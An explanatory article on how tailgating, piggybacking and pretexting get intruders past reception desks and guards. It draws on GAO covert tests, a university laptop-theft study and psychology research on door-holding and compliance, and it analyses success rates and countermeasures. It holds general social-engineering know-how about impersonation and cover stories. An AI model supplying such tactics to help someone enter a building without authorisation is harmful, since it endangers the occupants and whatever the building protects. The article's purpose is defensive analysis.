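# Tailgating, piggybacking and pretexting past reception desks and guards

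## What are tailgating, piggybacking and pretexting?

Tailgating, piggybacking and pretexting are ways of getting into a guarded building through its ordinary doors by exploiting the people who work there, without breaking a lock or stealing a card. They are forms of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access.

Suppose an office lobby has a reception desk and, beyond it, a door that employees unlock with a card. Three people who have no right to enter get through that door in different ways. The first is tailgating: he follows an employee and slips in unnoticed before the door closes. The second is piggybacking: he arrives with an employee who notices a stranger but holds the door open out of courtesy. The third is pretexting: he tells the receptionist he has come for a repair that nobody ordered, and the receptionist unlocks the door. A call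 to the employee who had supposedly asked for the repair would have exposed the lie.

Tailgating is following an authorized person through a controlled door without that person's agreement, often unnoticed. Piggybacking is entering with an authorized person who knowingly lets the follower in. Pretexting is using a false identity and a false reason for being present to get someone to grant access.

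Many writers do not distinguish tailgating from piggybacking. Elon University's *Protect your building access* does, and in its example of tailgating, a man running late swipes his card and someone slips in behind him without his consent. But TechTarget's dictionary entry *tailgating (piggybacking)* treats the words as synonyms, as does *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu (2022), in *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace*, use "tailgating" both when the intruder asks an employee to hold the door and when the employee notices nothing. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, also counts a request to hold the door as tailgating, while US airport audits use "piggybacking"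 for both cases. A published count of tailgating incidents may therefore combine cases where the employee saw nobody with cases where the employee let a stranger in out of politeness. The remedies differ, since a door that admits one person at a time helps in the first case, while in the second employees have to learn to refuse.

"Pretexting" also has a wider meaning, and it was associated with telephone records before it was associated with doors. In the best-known case, which Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues recount, the security department of the computer company HP hired an outside investigator to find out who was leaking boardroom conversations to the press. The investigator obtained call records from telephone companies by impersonating board members and journalists. The scandal led to a 2006 US law that made tricking a telephone company into releasing such records a crime punishable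 by up to ten years in prison. The same paper lists impersonation as a separate technique from the invented story. The two nearly always occur together at a reception desk, so "pretexting" here covers both.

### What an entrance has to establish

At a controlled entrance, a person or device has to check who someone is, whether they are allowed in, and whether they are entering alone before letting them through.

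Electronic access systems are mostly built around the first. NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* covers the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a smart card carried by US federal employees. It sorts proofs of identity into three factors: something a person has (the card), something the person knows (a PIN) and something the person is (a fingerprint or iris). Confidence in the cardholder's identity rises with the number of factors the system checks. A guard's visual check of the card ranks lowest, providing "LITTLE to NO" confidence. Color printers can produce a passable copy, and although a trained guard would probably catch it on close inspection, many guards only glance at the card. NIST recommends having a reader verify the card electronically, either instead of the visual check or alongside it.

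Identifying a person and deciding whether to let them in are separate steps. Under NIST's card guidelines, a successful card read establishes the person's identity, and the access system must then find that identity on the organization's list of people approved for that door. The list has to be current. If the system uses a stored copy of each card's status, a card that the issuer has revoked will still work at the door until the next update. NIST's catalogue of controls therefore requires organizations to review their access lists regularly and remove people who no longer need to enter.

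A receptionist who copies a name from a driver's license into a visitors' book still doesn't know whether anyone inside expects the visitor. The Interagency Security Committee's *Facility Access Control* (2020), the US government's guidance for its nonmilitary buildings, recommends checking identity documents when the guard has a use for the result, such as comparing the name with a list of invited or barred people. The check is least effective when it is not part of a wider security strategy.

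An ordinary card reader cannot determine how many people went through, which is the third question. It authenticates a card but does not detect a second person in the doorway, and the door stays open until it swings shut, or longer if the employee holds it. Better identification does not help. TechTarget points out that even when a retina scanner works as intended, unauthorized people can still get in behind the person it scanned.

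Some systems reject a card that has already been used within a set period, such as half an hour. This stops an employee from passing a card back to a friend outside, but it doesn't stop a follower who never presents a card. The US military design criteria in *UFC 4-021-02NF* describe turnstiles as a simple measure against tailgating but easy to defeat, and suggest guards or high-security vestibules where the risk is serious. A vestibule is a small space between two sets of interlocking doors. The system can hold a person there while it verifies authorization, and can limit how many people enter at once. NIST allows the doors to be fully automatic or to have a guard who controls the number of people inside. Either arrangement may slow entry, according to the military criteria.

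The three intruders in the lobby got past these questions in different ways. The tailgater avoided being counted. The card reader correctly identified the employee's card and the employee's right to enter, but nothing registered a second person, so nobody asked who that person was. In the piggybacking case, the employee saw the stranger but guessed at the stranger's identity and right to enter, for reasons that have more to do with manners than with security. In the pretexting case, the receptionist knows that exactly one visitor is going in, but is deceived about the visitor's identity, right to enter, or both. The visitor may give a false name, or may show a genuine license and lie only about the purpose of the visit. Inspecting the license cannot expose a lie about the purpose, so the receptionist has to confirm it with a record or a colleague that the visitor does not control.

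So no single measure covers all three. A vestibule would have stopped the first intruder, but it can't stop the third once the receptionist has decided to open it. Requiring every visitor's host to come down to the lobby would catch the third intruder but not the first, who never went near the desk.

The methods also leave different traces. A visitor who gives a false story usually leaves a record. Visitor records under NIST's catalogue and most visitor procedures include a name, an organization, a purpose, a host and the times of arrival and departure, and these entries can later turn out to be false. A follower leaves nothing in the door's log, which shows one employee entering normally. The catalogue lists "out-of-sequence accesses" among the signs of suspicious activity. A log can reveal one when an employee follows a colleague through the outer door and then uses a card at an inner one.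 A stranger without a card produces no such mismatch, so only a camera, a sensor or another person can detect the entry.

### The layers of a building

In most guarded buildings, a person must be allowed through several times between the street and whatever is being protected. The details vary, but four layers are common.

| Layer | Who or what decides | Usual basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
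| Site boundary: fence, vehicle gate or street door | A guard or an automatic gate; often nobody, if the public may enter | A pass or an appointment |
| Lobby | A receptionist or guard, sometimes with turnstiles | A staff card, or a visitor's name on a list |
| Office floor | A card reader at the door, then any employee nearby | A card read, then a visible badge or a familiar face |
| Restricted room, such as a server room | A stricter reader, sometimes a guard | A shorter access list, and a PIN or fingerprint as well as the card |

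The arrangement is meant to require stronger proof the further inside a person goes. Route Fifty's *NIST guidance on PIV cards* (2008) describes an early version of the federal model, in which anyone could enter an unrestricted area, a "controlled" area required one authentication factor, a "limited" area two and an "exclusion" area at least three. The current guidelines still use those names. Under NIST's catalogue, rooms with a concentration of computer equipment can also have their own authorization check, in addition to the one at the building's entrance, so that people allowed into the building don't automatically get access to the machines.

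Requiring more authentication factors raises confidence in the identity of the person who presents the card, but it does not check how many people go through the door. A server room with a card, a PIN and a fingerprint reader on an ordinary hinged door therefore has the same weakness as the lobby. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues note that badge-and-PIN doors fail when an authorized person accompanies the intruder.

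Even where doors have card readers, people make many of the decisions about who gets in. In NIST's catalogue, "guards" include professional security staff, administrative staff and ordinary users of a computer system. On an office floor, the last two groups may be the only guards. Once a stranger is past the card reader, the remaining safeguard is a challenge, in which an employee asks the stranger to show a badge, give a reason for being there or go to reception. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues observe that a policy against tailgating works only if employees are willing to question people and people are willing to display their badges.

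Legitimate visitors who don't have a card are usually given an escort, an authorized employee who stays with them throughout the visit. If the receptionist was wrong to admit someone, a careful escort can still keep that person away from anything valuable, as long as the escort doesn't leave them alone. Escorting also creates opportunities for tailgating. One audit study cited by Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues found that tailgating often happened as employees took visitors into service rooms.

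At an AI company, the innermost layer of security may protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's monitoring and controls. This gives competitors and foreign states a reason to steal the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time.

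### Penetration tests and covert tests

Much of what is known about these methods comes from people hired by building owners to try them. A physical penetration test is an authorized attempt to enter a building and find weaknesses in its security. These tests may involve locks and alarms as well as people, and testers normally try not to damage anything.

Testers must get authorization first, because without it the test is a break-in. The client and the testing firm agree on which sites and methods the test will cover and how much the testers will know beforehand. In a black-box test, they may start with little more than an address. In a white-box test, the client supplies building layouts and known weaknesses, which saves time and makes success more likely. The two sides then write rules of engagement. ISACA's examples of what these rules must settle include whether the testers should stop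 once they are past the front desk or carry on to the server room, and whether they may remove documents or only photograph them. Finally, the client's management, security staff and lawyers approve a written authorization, which testers call the "Get Out of Jail Free" letter, that identifies the testers and sets out what they may do.

In a covert test, the guards and receptionists on duty are not told about the test and believe they are dealing with an ordinary visitor. Someone senior knows, because the test requires a signed letter of authorization. ISACA describes the mildest form of announced inspection, a walkthrough in which an assessor, often with an escort, tours the building and points out what an intruder might exploit. A walkthrough costs less than a covert test and can reveal a door that fails to latch or a camera that faces a wall. It cannot show whether the receptionist would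 have called to verify a visitor, because people tend to follow the procedure when they know an inspector is watching.

NIST's catalogue lets organizations choose whether attempts are announced or unannounced and how often to make them. The stricter US defense checklist in STIG Viewer's *Physical Penetration Testing* (2026) calls for periodic, unannounced attempts to get into key computing facilities, and an assessor should record a deficiency if a fixed site has gone 12 months without a test. It also suggests using testers from the host installation's security force or from outside, so that most people at the site will not recognize them.

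Testers usually summarize the outcome as a success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that got someone inside or the share of sites where at least one attempt did. If a team tries four times at each of ten buildings and gets in once at five of them, its success rate is 12.5 percent by attempt and 50 percent by site.

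## How often do testers get in?

In published tests that report both attempts and successes, testers got in between half the time and every time. These tests are few and did not all measure the same thing. One counted guarded buildings that undercover agents entered, another hospitals where an investigator reached a staff area, and a third laptops that students carried off. Commercial firms also test buildings for their clients, but much of what they publish is anecdotal.

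### Guarded government buildings

The most one-sided result comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the audit agency of the US Congress. In April and May 2000, its undercover agents posed as armed police officers and federal agents at 19 federal sites and two commercial airports, and got into all 21. Robert Hast, who oversaw the operation, described it to a House Judiciary subcommittee (*Breaches of Security at Federal Agencies and Airports*, 2000).

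The subcommittee's chairman had asked GAO to find out what someone could do with a false police badge. GAO chose sites that mattered to national security, intelligence or criminal justice, or that had symbolic or historic importance. *Security* (Hast, 2000) lists the Pentagon and the headquarters of the CIA and the FBI among them. Every site required visitors to be screened and appeared to have metal detectors and x-ray machines. The agents scouted some of the sites as members of the public. They then went in as teams of two or three, claiming to be armed officers and in most cases showing a badge and an identity card. At least one agent in each team carried a bag. They got themselves and the bag inside without being screened.

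The agents entered 18 of the 21 sites on the first visit and the other three on the second. Their success rate was 86 percent for first visits, 87.5 percent for all 24 visits, and 100 percent by site. The first-visit rate is the better guide to how often a single attempt succeeds, while the site rate is the better guide to what a team can do if it is free to come back.

GAO's *Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (2000) reports that nobody at any site challenged the agents' credentials, which looked nothing like genuine ones. Two guards enforced rules for visiting police without checking that the agents were police. At a historic site, a uniformed officer approached the agents after a few minutes and said that local police, unlike federal agents, had to leave their guns in a lock box in the basement. The agents said they had no time to stay, and left. At the Department of Transportation,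 a guard told one agent that armed visitors needed a special pass, but the agent's partner was already in the elevator. Either guard could have exposed the agents by independently looking up the number of the force or agency they named and calling it.

Stricter checks at the airports did not stop the agents. At Reagan National, near Washington, contract guards looked at their badges and let them through. At Orlando, a guard stayed with the agents for about ten minutes until a police officer arrived, examined their credentials and let them through.

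GAO's agents got immediately outside the office of a cabinet secretary or agency head at 15 of the 16 sites that had one. They tried to enter five of these offices and got into all of them. Only three sites required an escort. At all three, the agents took an unsearched bag into a restroom without the escort, and at one they later separated from the escort and walked around for about 15 minutes.

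These impostors were unusually convincing. Hast, who was in charge of the test, and the two agents who testified beside him had each spent 20 years or more in the Secret Service. Henry Hyde, who chaired the full committee, remarked that the country's adversaries had not learned to hire people who look like policemen. Hast said GAO left the White House out of the 21 sites because the staff there knew the agents and because the method would not have worked there anyway.

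The result is also old. The test took place in the spring of 2000, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the subcommittee's chairman, Bill McCollum, said at the hearing that some of the agencies had already begun to change their procedures. The test showed that a particular pretext, used by people who could make it convincing, worked at practically any federal building where they tried it. McCollum blamed a custom among security officers of waving through anyone they took for a fellow officer. That custom would not have helped a false courier or a false new hire, so the 100 percent figure does not apply to them.

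### Buildings open to the public

In 2025, GAO tested security at medical facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Anyone may walk into a hospital lobby, so the investigators tried to get from public areas into nonpublic ones. They succeeded at eight of the 16 facilities they tested, entering staff offices, storage areas, patient treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood, according to GAO's *Facility Security* (2026). GAO mentions no false credentials or cover story in these attempts.

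At five of the other eight facilities, locked doors kept the investigators out. At two, staff stopped and questioned them, but only after they had entered the nonpublic space. At the last, an investigator got into staff areas before reaching locked doors. GAO's count gives a success rate of 50 percent, but if any entry into a nonpublic area counts as success, the rate is 11 of 16, or 69 percent.

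Locked doors stopped the investigators outright at five sites. Employees challenged them at two of the 11 sites where they got past the first door. Such challenges matter because VA policy relies on people to protect the least sensitive of these areas, where it requires VA police or other personnel to look at an identity card. GAO does not report how often an employee was close enough to notice the investigators, so two in 11 does not show how often staff who see a stranger will speak up.

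Another of GAO's tests at VA facilities comes closer to measuring that. An investigator sat in a waiting room and drank for at least five minutes from a bottle labeled as vodka, which VA rules prohibit. In 25 of 26 tests, no staff confronted the investigator. VA police or security guards were nearby in eight of the tests and did nothing. In nine, the investigators saw no security personnel, which may reflect a shortage, since 19.5 percent of VA police posts were vacant in May 2025. Investigators also carried a prohibited knife into all 30 facilities that GAO visited. At one, a metal detector sounded, but nobody questioned or searched the person who set it off. Government Executive (2026) compares these results with GAO's covert tests of contract guards across the government, reported a year earlier, in which guards missed prohibited items about half the time.

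GAO picked the 30 facilities for variety rather than at random, including large medical centers and small clinics, in urban and rural areas, from six of VA's 18 regional networks. It warns that the results do not generalize to all VA facilities. Investigators tried to enter nonpublic areas at 16 of the facilities, when they saw an opportunity, so the other 14 may have offered fewer openings. The rate across all 30 would be 27 percent if none of those 14 would have let an investigator in, and 73 percent if all of them would have.

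VA had no better figure of its own. GAO found that the department had not measured how well its security measures worked, for example by testing them. GAO later reported that VA produced a plan in June 2026 with the goal of starting to measure this by the end of June 2027.

Universities are about as open as hospitals. In the best-known test at one, Trajce Dimkov, a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff, telling them it was for a user survey. He asked them to keep the laptops chained to their desks, lock their doors when they went out and set a password. He then sent students to steal the laptops. According to the university's *Stealing for science* (2012), they succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts.

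Some of the students found an office unlocked. Others persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to unlock one, posed as technicians, or claimed they had left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and needed it urgently. A call to the office's occupant would have exposed any of these stories.

Those totals imply that the students eventually took every laptop. Dimkov lent out 30, and the university's account begins by stating that students had stolen 30 from staff, though it does not say outright that none was left. The summary of Dimkov's thesis on the work, *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* (2012), refers only to "more than 30 simulated thefts", without separating successes from failures. If each success was a different laptop, the success rate was 50 percent by attempt and 100 percent by laptop.

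Dimkov chose the staff at random, so his result is easier to interpret than GAO's. It is a fair estimate of how students would have fared against that university's employees, who had recently been instructed to guard what the students were after. In *Laptop theft*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010) combined tests of this kind with logs of real laptop thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control played a limited part in stopping theft and that employee awareness played the largest. The logs can't be used to calculate a success rate because they list missing laptops but not abandoned attempts.

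### What commercial testers publish

Firms that break into buildings for paying clients should have the best data, since they do it repeatedly and write a report each time. But those reports go to the clients, and the public mostly sees selected episodes. *Under The Hoodie* (2025), from the large American security company Rapid7, introduces a collection of testers' stories and states that the company conducts more than 1,000 security assessments a year. That number includes attacks on computer networks as well as on buildings, so it can't be used to calculate how often testers get into buildings. Rapid7's *This One Time on a Pen Test Part 5* (2018) is one tester's account of one physical test.

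NetSPI's *Not Your Average Bug Bounty* describes a 2021 test in which the company's testers compromised a high-security data center. This single case is enough to show that sophisticated controls at a well-protected site can fail when someone deceives the people who operate them. It can't show how often that happens, because the reader doesn't know how many other data centers turned the testers away. To turn such stories into a rate, a firm would have to publish the number of physical tests it carried out in some period, the number that succeeded, and what it counted as success. It would also help to know how many of the tests were covert and how much the client had told the testers in advance. Without those numbers, a firm's claim that its testers always get in is unsupported.

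Even a full count can mislead when the trials start past the reception desk. If a firm gave a stranger a valid badge, had him walk around offices posing as a temporary worker, and reported that he saw confidential papers in nine trials out of ten, the 90 percent would measure how often a person can see such papers once everyone assumes he belongs there. It would not measure how often intruders get in, because he never had to. The figure would also depend on what the firm counted, since glimpsing one confidential page is much easier than carrying off a file.

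### How much the small numbers can establish

Chance can strongly affect the result of even a perfectly fair test of 16 or 21 buildings. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The method used to calculate it captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of samples.

The agents got into all 21 sites. If their true chance at each site had been 90 percent, they would have had an 11 percent chance of doing this, which is unremarkable. If it had been 80 percent, they would have had a less than 1 percent chance. By convention, the cut-off at each end of the interval is 2.5 percent, so the lower limit is the rate *p* at which *p*²¹ = 0.025. This gives an interval from about 84 to 100 percent.

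For eight successes in 16, the interval is 25 to 75 percent. If the true rate were about 25 percent, investigators would succeed at eight or more sites only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were about 75 percent, they would succeed at eight or fewer just as rarely. The interval is too wide to show whether an investigator at such a site would usually succeed or fail. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

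| Test | What counted as success | Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2000 | Entering a guarded site in one or two visits | 21 of 21 sites | 100% | 84–100% |
| House Judiciary Committee, same test | Entering at the first visit | 18 of 21 sites | 86% | 64–97% |
| GAO, 2025 | Gaining access to nonpublic space, by GAO's count | 8 of 16 sites | 50% | 25–75% |
| GAO, same test | Crossing into nonpublic space, even if staff or locks then intervened | 11 of 16 sites | 69% | 41–89% |
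| *Stealing for science* | Taking a loaned laptop | 30 of 60 attempts | 50% | 37–63% |

A perfect record is weaker evidence when it covers fewer tests. If a testing firm has got into ten buildings out of ten, its true success rate could still, by this standard, be as low as about 69 percent. If it has got into three out of three, the rate could be as low as 29 percent.

The intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample. They assume that the sites were chosen at random and that the results were independent of one another. GAO did not choose its sites at random in either test. In 2000 the results were probably linked, because the same few agents used the same pretext on guards who shared the same habits. If one cause explains all 21 successes, they are weaker evidence than 21 independent successes, and the plausible range for any other intruder's success rate is wider than 84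 to 100 percent.

### What distorts the figures

The choice of sites affects how often testers get in. GAO chose its own sites, but in commercial work the client decides which buildings the testers may try. One client may send them to the office it worries about most, and another to a new headquarters that it expects to do well, so the choice could raise or lower commercial success rates. Companies that never hire testers don't appear in the figures.

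Published accounts tend to overstate how often testers get in. Suppose a firm tries 100 buildings in a year, gets into 60, and writes up ten of the jobs, nine of them successes. Someone who read all ten accounts would put the success rate at 90 percent. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a tester whom the receptionist turned away after two minutes has little to write about. The counts from GAO and Twente are less biased because they include the failures, although an alarming result is more likely to get a congressional hearing or a press release.

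The rules of a test can hold testers back or help them. *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues, 2010) aims to limit the distress that tests cause employees, and warns that badly run tests can violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organization. Testers who follow rules meant to prevent such harm will sometimes stop where a thief, who need not care about it, would continue. Testers are also short of time. The agents in 2000 got through eight agencies in a single day, whereas a foreign intelligence service could spend months on one.

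On the other hand, testers have a letter of authorization, so they don't risk prison. They can be bolder than a real intruder and are less likely to look nervous. In white-box tests, the client also briefs the testers beforehand, so the success rate is that of an intruder with help from an insider.

Getting into a building doesn't guarantee reaching what it protects. If an intruder had an 80 percent chance of getting through each of three stages (a lobby, an office floor and the entrance to a restricted room), and the chances were independent, the intruder would reach the room 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A test that stopped at the lobby would therefore greatly overstate the danger. In practice, an early success often makes the later ones easier. At one department in 2000, the guards gave the agents passes marked to show that they needed no escort, so anyone who met them upstairs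 could see that security had apparently cleared them. The rate for the innermost room therefore lies between the product of the three chances and the lowest of them, and only a test that goes all the way to the room can measure it. GAO's agents went as far as office suites, which doesn't establish that they could have entered a vault or a computer room in the same buildings.

Warnings can spoil a test by making security look better than it is. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that officials of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, had disclosed covert airport tests in 2006. If testers would normally get past 60 percent of checkpoints, but staff at a third of the checkpoints have been tipped off and stop everyone, the measured rate falls to 40 percent. An auditor who doesn't know about the leak will report 40 percent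 as the normal rate.

Some people have to know about a test in advance. At Twente, the researchers told the security staff so that no student would be jailed. It is hard to tell how this affected the result, because guards who knew about the experiment may have watched more closely for students with laptops, or may have let them go, assuming they were part of it. The employees who had the laptops knew they should protect them but believed they were taking part in a survey.

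### What repeated attempts do to the odds

An intruder who fails can come back. If every attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of getting in at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. With a 50 percent chance per attempt, two attempts both fail a quarter of the time, so the chance of getting in is 75 percent. Five attempts all fail about 3 percent of the time, which raises it to 97 percent. Persistence pays even against a much better building. One that stops nine intruders out of ten will let in someone who tries seven times slightly more often than not, with a chance of 52 percent.

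The totals from Twente are consistent with this but don't prove it, because other patterns would produce the same totals. At 50 percent per attempt, a laptop takes two attempts on average, so 30 laptops should take about 60 attempts, as they did. But the students could also have taken 20 laptops on the first try and needed four tries for each of the remaining ten, which also makes 60. Most of the offices would then have been very easy to rob and a minority fairly hard, and the success rate would not have been 50 percent in either group.

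Real attempts are not independent, partly because some buildings are consistently easier to enter than others. Suppose that half of all buildings admit any plausible visitor and the other half admit none. An intruder who picks a building at random has a 50 percent chance of getting in on the first attempt. The formula gives 97 percent after five attempts at the same building, but the true figure is still 50 percent, because a building that turns the intruder away once will do so every time. Some of VA's facilities may be like this. An investigator stopped by a locked door would probably have been stopped by it again the next day.

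Intruders also learn from failure, which can improve their chances on later attempts. After a receptionist turns them away, they know more about the procedure and can return with a better story or when someone else is at the desk. GAO's agents succeeded on all three of their second visits in 2000, but this is weak evidence of learning. If their chance of success had stayed at 86 percent per visit, they would still have had a 63 percent chance of succeeding all three times.

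The defenders can learn too, and for them the important thing is whether anyone reports a failed attempt. Let *r* be the chance that a refusal leads to a report, and suppose that a report alerts every entrance and ends the intruder's chances. An intruder who is willing to keep trying indefinitely then gets in with probability

*p* ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

The term (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) is the chance that an attempt fails and nobody reports it, which leaves the intruder free to try again. With *p* at 50 percent and no reporting, he is certain to get in eventually. If staff report half of their refusals, his chance drops to 67 percent. If they report all of them, it is 50 percent, the same as for a single attempt.

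Real reports don't work this perfectly, since a description may be vague or an accomplice may come next time. But the calculation is still a reason to record refusals as carefully as break-ins. A receptionist who turns away a man with a doubtful story can warn staff at the other entrances about him. A locked door stops him just as well, but nobody will know he tried it unless it has an alarm or a camera that somebody watches.

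## Why do employees let strangers through doors?

Staff can report a suspicious visitor only if they first notice and question one, and in GAO's tests at veterans' hospitals they seldom did. Employees hold doors for strangers out of habit more than carelessness, since people do the same all day in shops, libraries and hotels. Stopping a stranger to ask for proof is also unpleasant, so many people avoid it even when they have doubts.

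Psychologists have studied these habits for decades, though seldom at office doors. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues found that most studies of in-person social engineering rely on anecdotes, and that the field lacks peer-reviewed quantitative experiments. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from students, pedestrians and ferry passengers, and applying it to employees takes some inference.

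### Holding the door

In *Etiquette and Effort* (2011), Santamaria and Rosenbaum studied why people hold doors for others. They filmed 148 people going through the patio door of a student union building at Pennsylvania State University, and noted how often and for how long someone held it for the next person (Improbable Research, *Etiquette and effort*, 2011). People were more likely to hold the door when the follower was closer, and when there were two followers rather than one (Azaad and Sebanz, *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, 2025).

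Santamaria and Rosenbaum explain door-holding as a way to reduce people's total effort. Suppose opening the door takes each person an effort *e*, and holding it takes the first person an extra effort *h*. Two people opening it separately takes 2*e* in total, while holding it takes *e* + *h*, which is less whenever *h* is smaller than *e*. With *n* followers, holding saves effort whenever *h* is smaller than *ne*. A distant follower means a longer wait and a larger *h*, while a second follower doubles the effort the followers save, so the explanation fits both observations. It doesn't exclude good manners, which Rosenbaum, in the Association for Psychological Science's *More Reasons to Be Nice*, said were "undoubtedly part of it".

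This calculation leaves out whether the follower has a right to enter. If anything, a lock makes holding the door more attractive, because a colleague who follows also avoids having to find a card.

Azaad and Sebanz doubt that effort is what people try to save. A shorter task usually takes less effort and less time, so they designed a touchscreen game that separates effort from time. Pairs of players dragged objects either to a goal that needed both of them or to one that needed only one. Since the partners moved at the same time, working together doubled the effort without adding time. In the first experiment, with 20 players, people favored the joint goal when it was closer, even when it meant more total dragging. In the last experiment, distance affected neither time nor effort, yet players still preferred the closer goal as long as the objects' positions were conspicuous. The players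 seem to have used distance as a rule of thumb for choosing a goal.

Dragging shapes across a screen is very different from holding a door. But if people holding doors use the same shortcut, an employee reacts to how close the follower is before thinking about who it is. That would help explain why people who know the rule against piggybacking break it.

Courtesy at doors also depends on who receives it. Improbable Research's *Holding the door open for others* (2014) describes research that found that men seldom have a door held for them to walk through first. When a male helper did this for randomly chosen passersby, the men reported lower self-esteem than men who had opened the door themselves, while women were unaffected. Testers may therefore get different results depending on who stands at the door.

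Strangers can also hold doors for employees. Fox, Araujo and colleagues (2015), in *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks and Reciprocal Help?*, ran two field experiments at the University of Southern California. In one, with 194 people, a man carrying a box held a door and then spilled some pens. People helped him more often if he had gone out of his way to hold the door than if he had propped it open with his shoulder while looking at his phone. In the other, a woman held the door, and a different person then asked for help with a survey. Eleven of 40 people agreed after the considerate door-holding, 16 of 40 after the casual kind and 12 of 40 after none. Chance could easily produce these differences, so the favor had no clear effect on whether people helped someone else. In a building with two doors in a row, an employee may feel slightly obliged to return the favor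 to a stranger who held the first one. If the employee lets each person use their own card at the second door, it will be clear that the stranger doesn't have one.

### Refusing a request

A person who asks an employee to hold the door, or tells a receptionist a story, is making a request, and people grant strangers' requests far more often than the askers expect. In Flynn and Lake's *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (2008), participants predicted how many people would agree to help them, then went out and asked. They underestimated agreement by as much as 50 percent. Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, continued the work with other colleagues. By the time of her *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016), participants had made various requests of more than 14,000 strangers and had underestimated agreement by 48 percent on average.

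Flynn and Lake traced the error to what each side pays attention to. The person asking thinks about how much time or trouble the favor will take, while the person being asked also has to think about the awkwardness of saying no.

Lending a phone or giving directions is harmless, so these results might only show that people are kind. Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu (2013), in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions*, therefore tested improper requests. In the first experiment, students asked other students to sign a form falsely stating that they had heard a talk about a new course. The askers expected to approach 8.5 people on average to get three signatures, but needed 4.4. In the second, they asked people to write "pickle" in ink in what looked like a library book, and needed 4.7 people rather than the 10.7 they expected. About two in three strangers agreed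 to each request, roughly twice the share the askers had predicted. Some of those asked to write in the book objected that it was vandalism or worried about getting into trouble.

Seven of the 52 students recruited for the first experiment quit after reading the instructions, before asking anyone. Their predictions were much more pessimistic, averaging 18 people. Many would-be intruders may likewise never try, because they assume the first employee they meet will stop them.

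Employees can misjudge how likely they are to refuse a request made in person. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) had an experimenter ask students who had come for a study to unlock their phones and hand them over, to be taken out of the room "to check for some things." Of 103 students, 100 did. The researchers randomly assigned another 100 students only to imagine the request, in the same seat and with the same experimenter. Of these, 28 percent thought they would comply, and 14 percent thought a reasonable person would. A manager who writes a rule that staff must turn strangers away is in much the same position as the students who only imagined the request.

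This experiment is more relevant to security than the earlier ones because the students had something to lose. Half of them kept passwords or other sensitive information on their phones. The experimenters were undergraduates in everyday clothes, with no authority beyond running the study. Even so, 56 of the 103 students handed over their phones without hesitating. Fewer than ten asked what the search was for, which is the central question when challenging someone at a door.

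Students in a laboratory expect an experimenter to make odd requests for good reasons, and they may assume that the university would not allow anything harmful. An employee who meets a stranger at a side door has no such assurance, so the 97 percent figure is probably too high for workplaces.

Researchers also disagree about why people agree to requests. Bohns and her colleagues hold that people say yes largely because refusing is awkward. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, suggest that askers also underestimate other people's wish to be helpful. The two accounts predict much the same behavior when someone wants directions, but they differ when a request helps nobody in any obvious way. The phone experiment involved such a request, and it favors awkwardness, since the students gave up their phones without evidently helping the experimenter. Both motives could be at work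 when a stranger with full hands is waiting at a door. Walking the stranger to reception lets an employee be both helpful and careful, though an employee who dreads the conversation will find that awkward too.

The stranger's physical presence seems to matter. *Ask in Person* reports that people underestimate how often others will agree to a request made in person but overestimate it for requests sent by email. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* suggests, based on one field study and two laboratory experiments, that people comply to avoid the disappointed or annoyed look they expect to see. The effect was weaker when the asker's face was inexpressive and among people less sensitive to faces. It helps a visitor at a desk, but not a tailgater who slips in unseen.

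Giving people a phrase for refusing a request consistently makes them feel freer to refuse, but it probably has little effect on whether they do. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer to say yes*, repeated the phone request and told every participant that they could refuse without penalty. They also gave half of them a phrase to use, such as "I'd rather not." In a pilot with 38 people, compliance was 95 percent without the phrase and 58 percent with it. In a larger experiment with the same wording and 323 people, it was 83 percent without the phrase and 78 percent with it. That difference could be due to chance, as could a drop from 80 to 70 percent in an earlier experiment with 174 people.

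### Why asking for a badge feels rude

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the standard account of this discomfort in *Politeness* (1987). People, in their theory, have a public standing, or "face," with two sides: they want others to approve of them, and they want to go about their business without interference. Many ordinary remarks threaten one side or the other, and politeness consists largely of ways to soften the threat. Brown and Levinson express how serious a threat is as a sum:

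*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

Here *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the power the listener has over the speaker, and *R* is how much the act imposes in that culture. The larger *W* is, the more the speaker will soften the remark, and if *W* is large enough, the speaker will say nothing.

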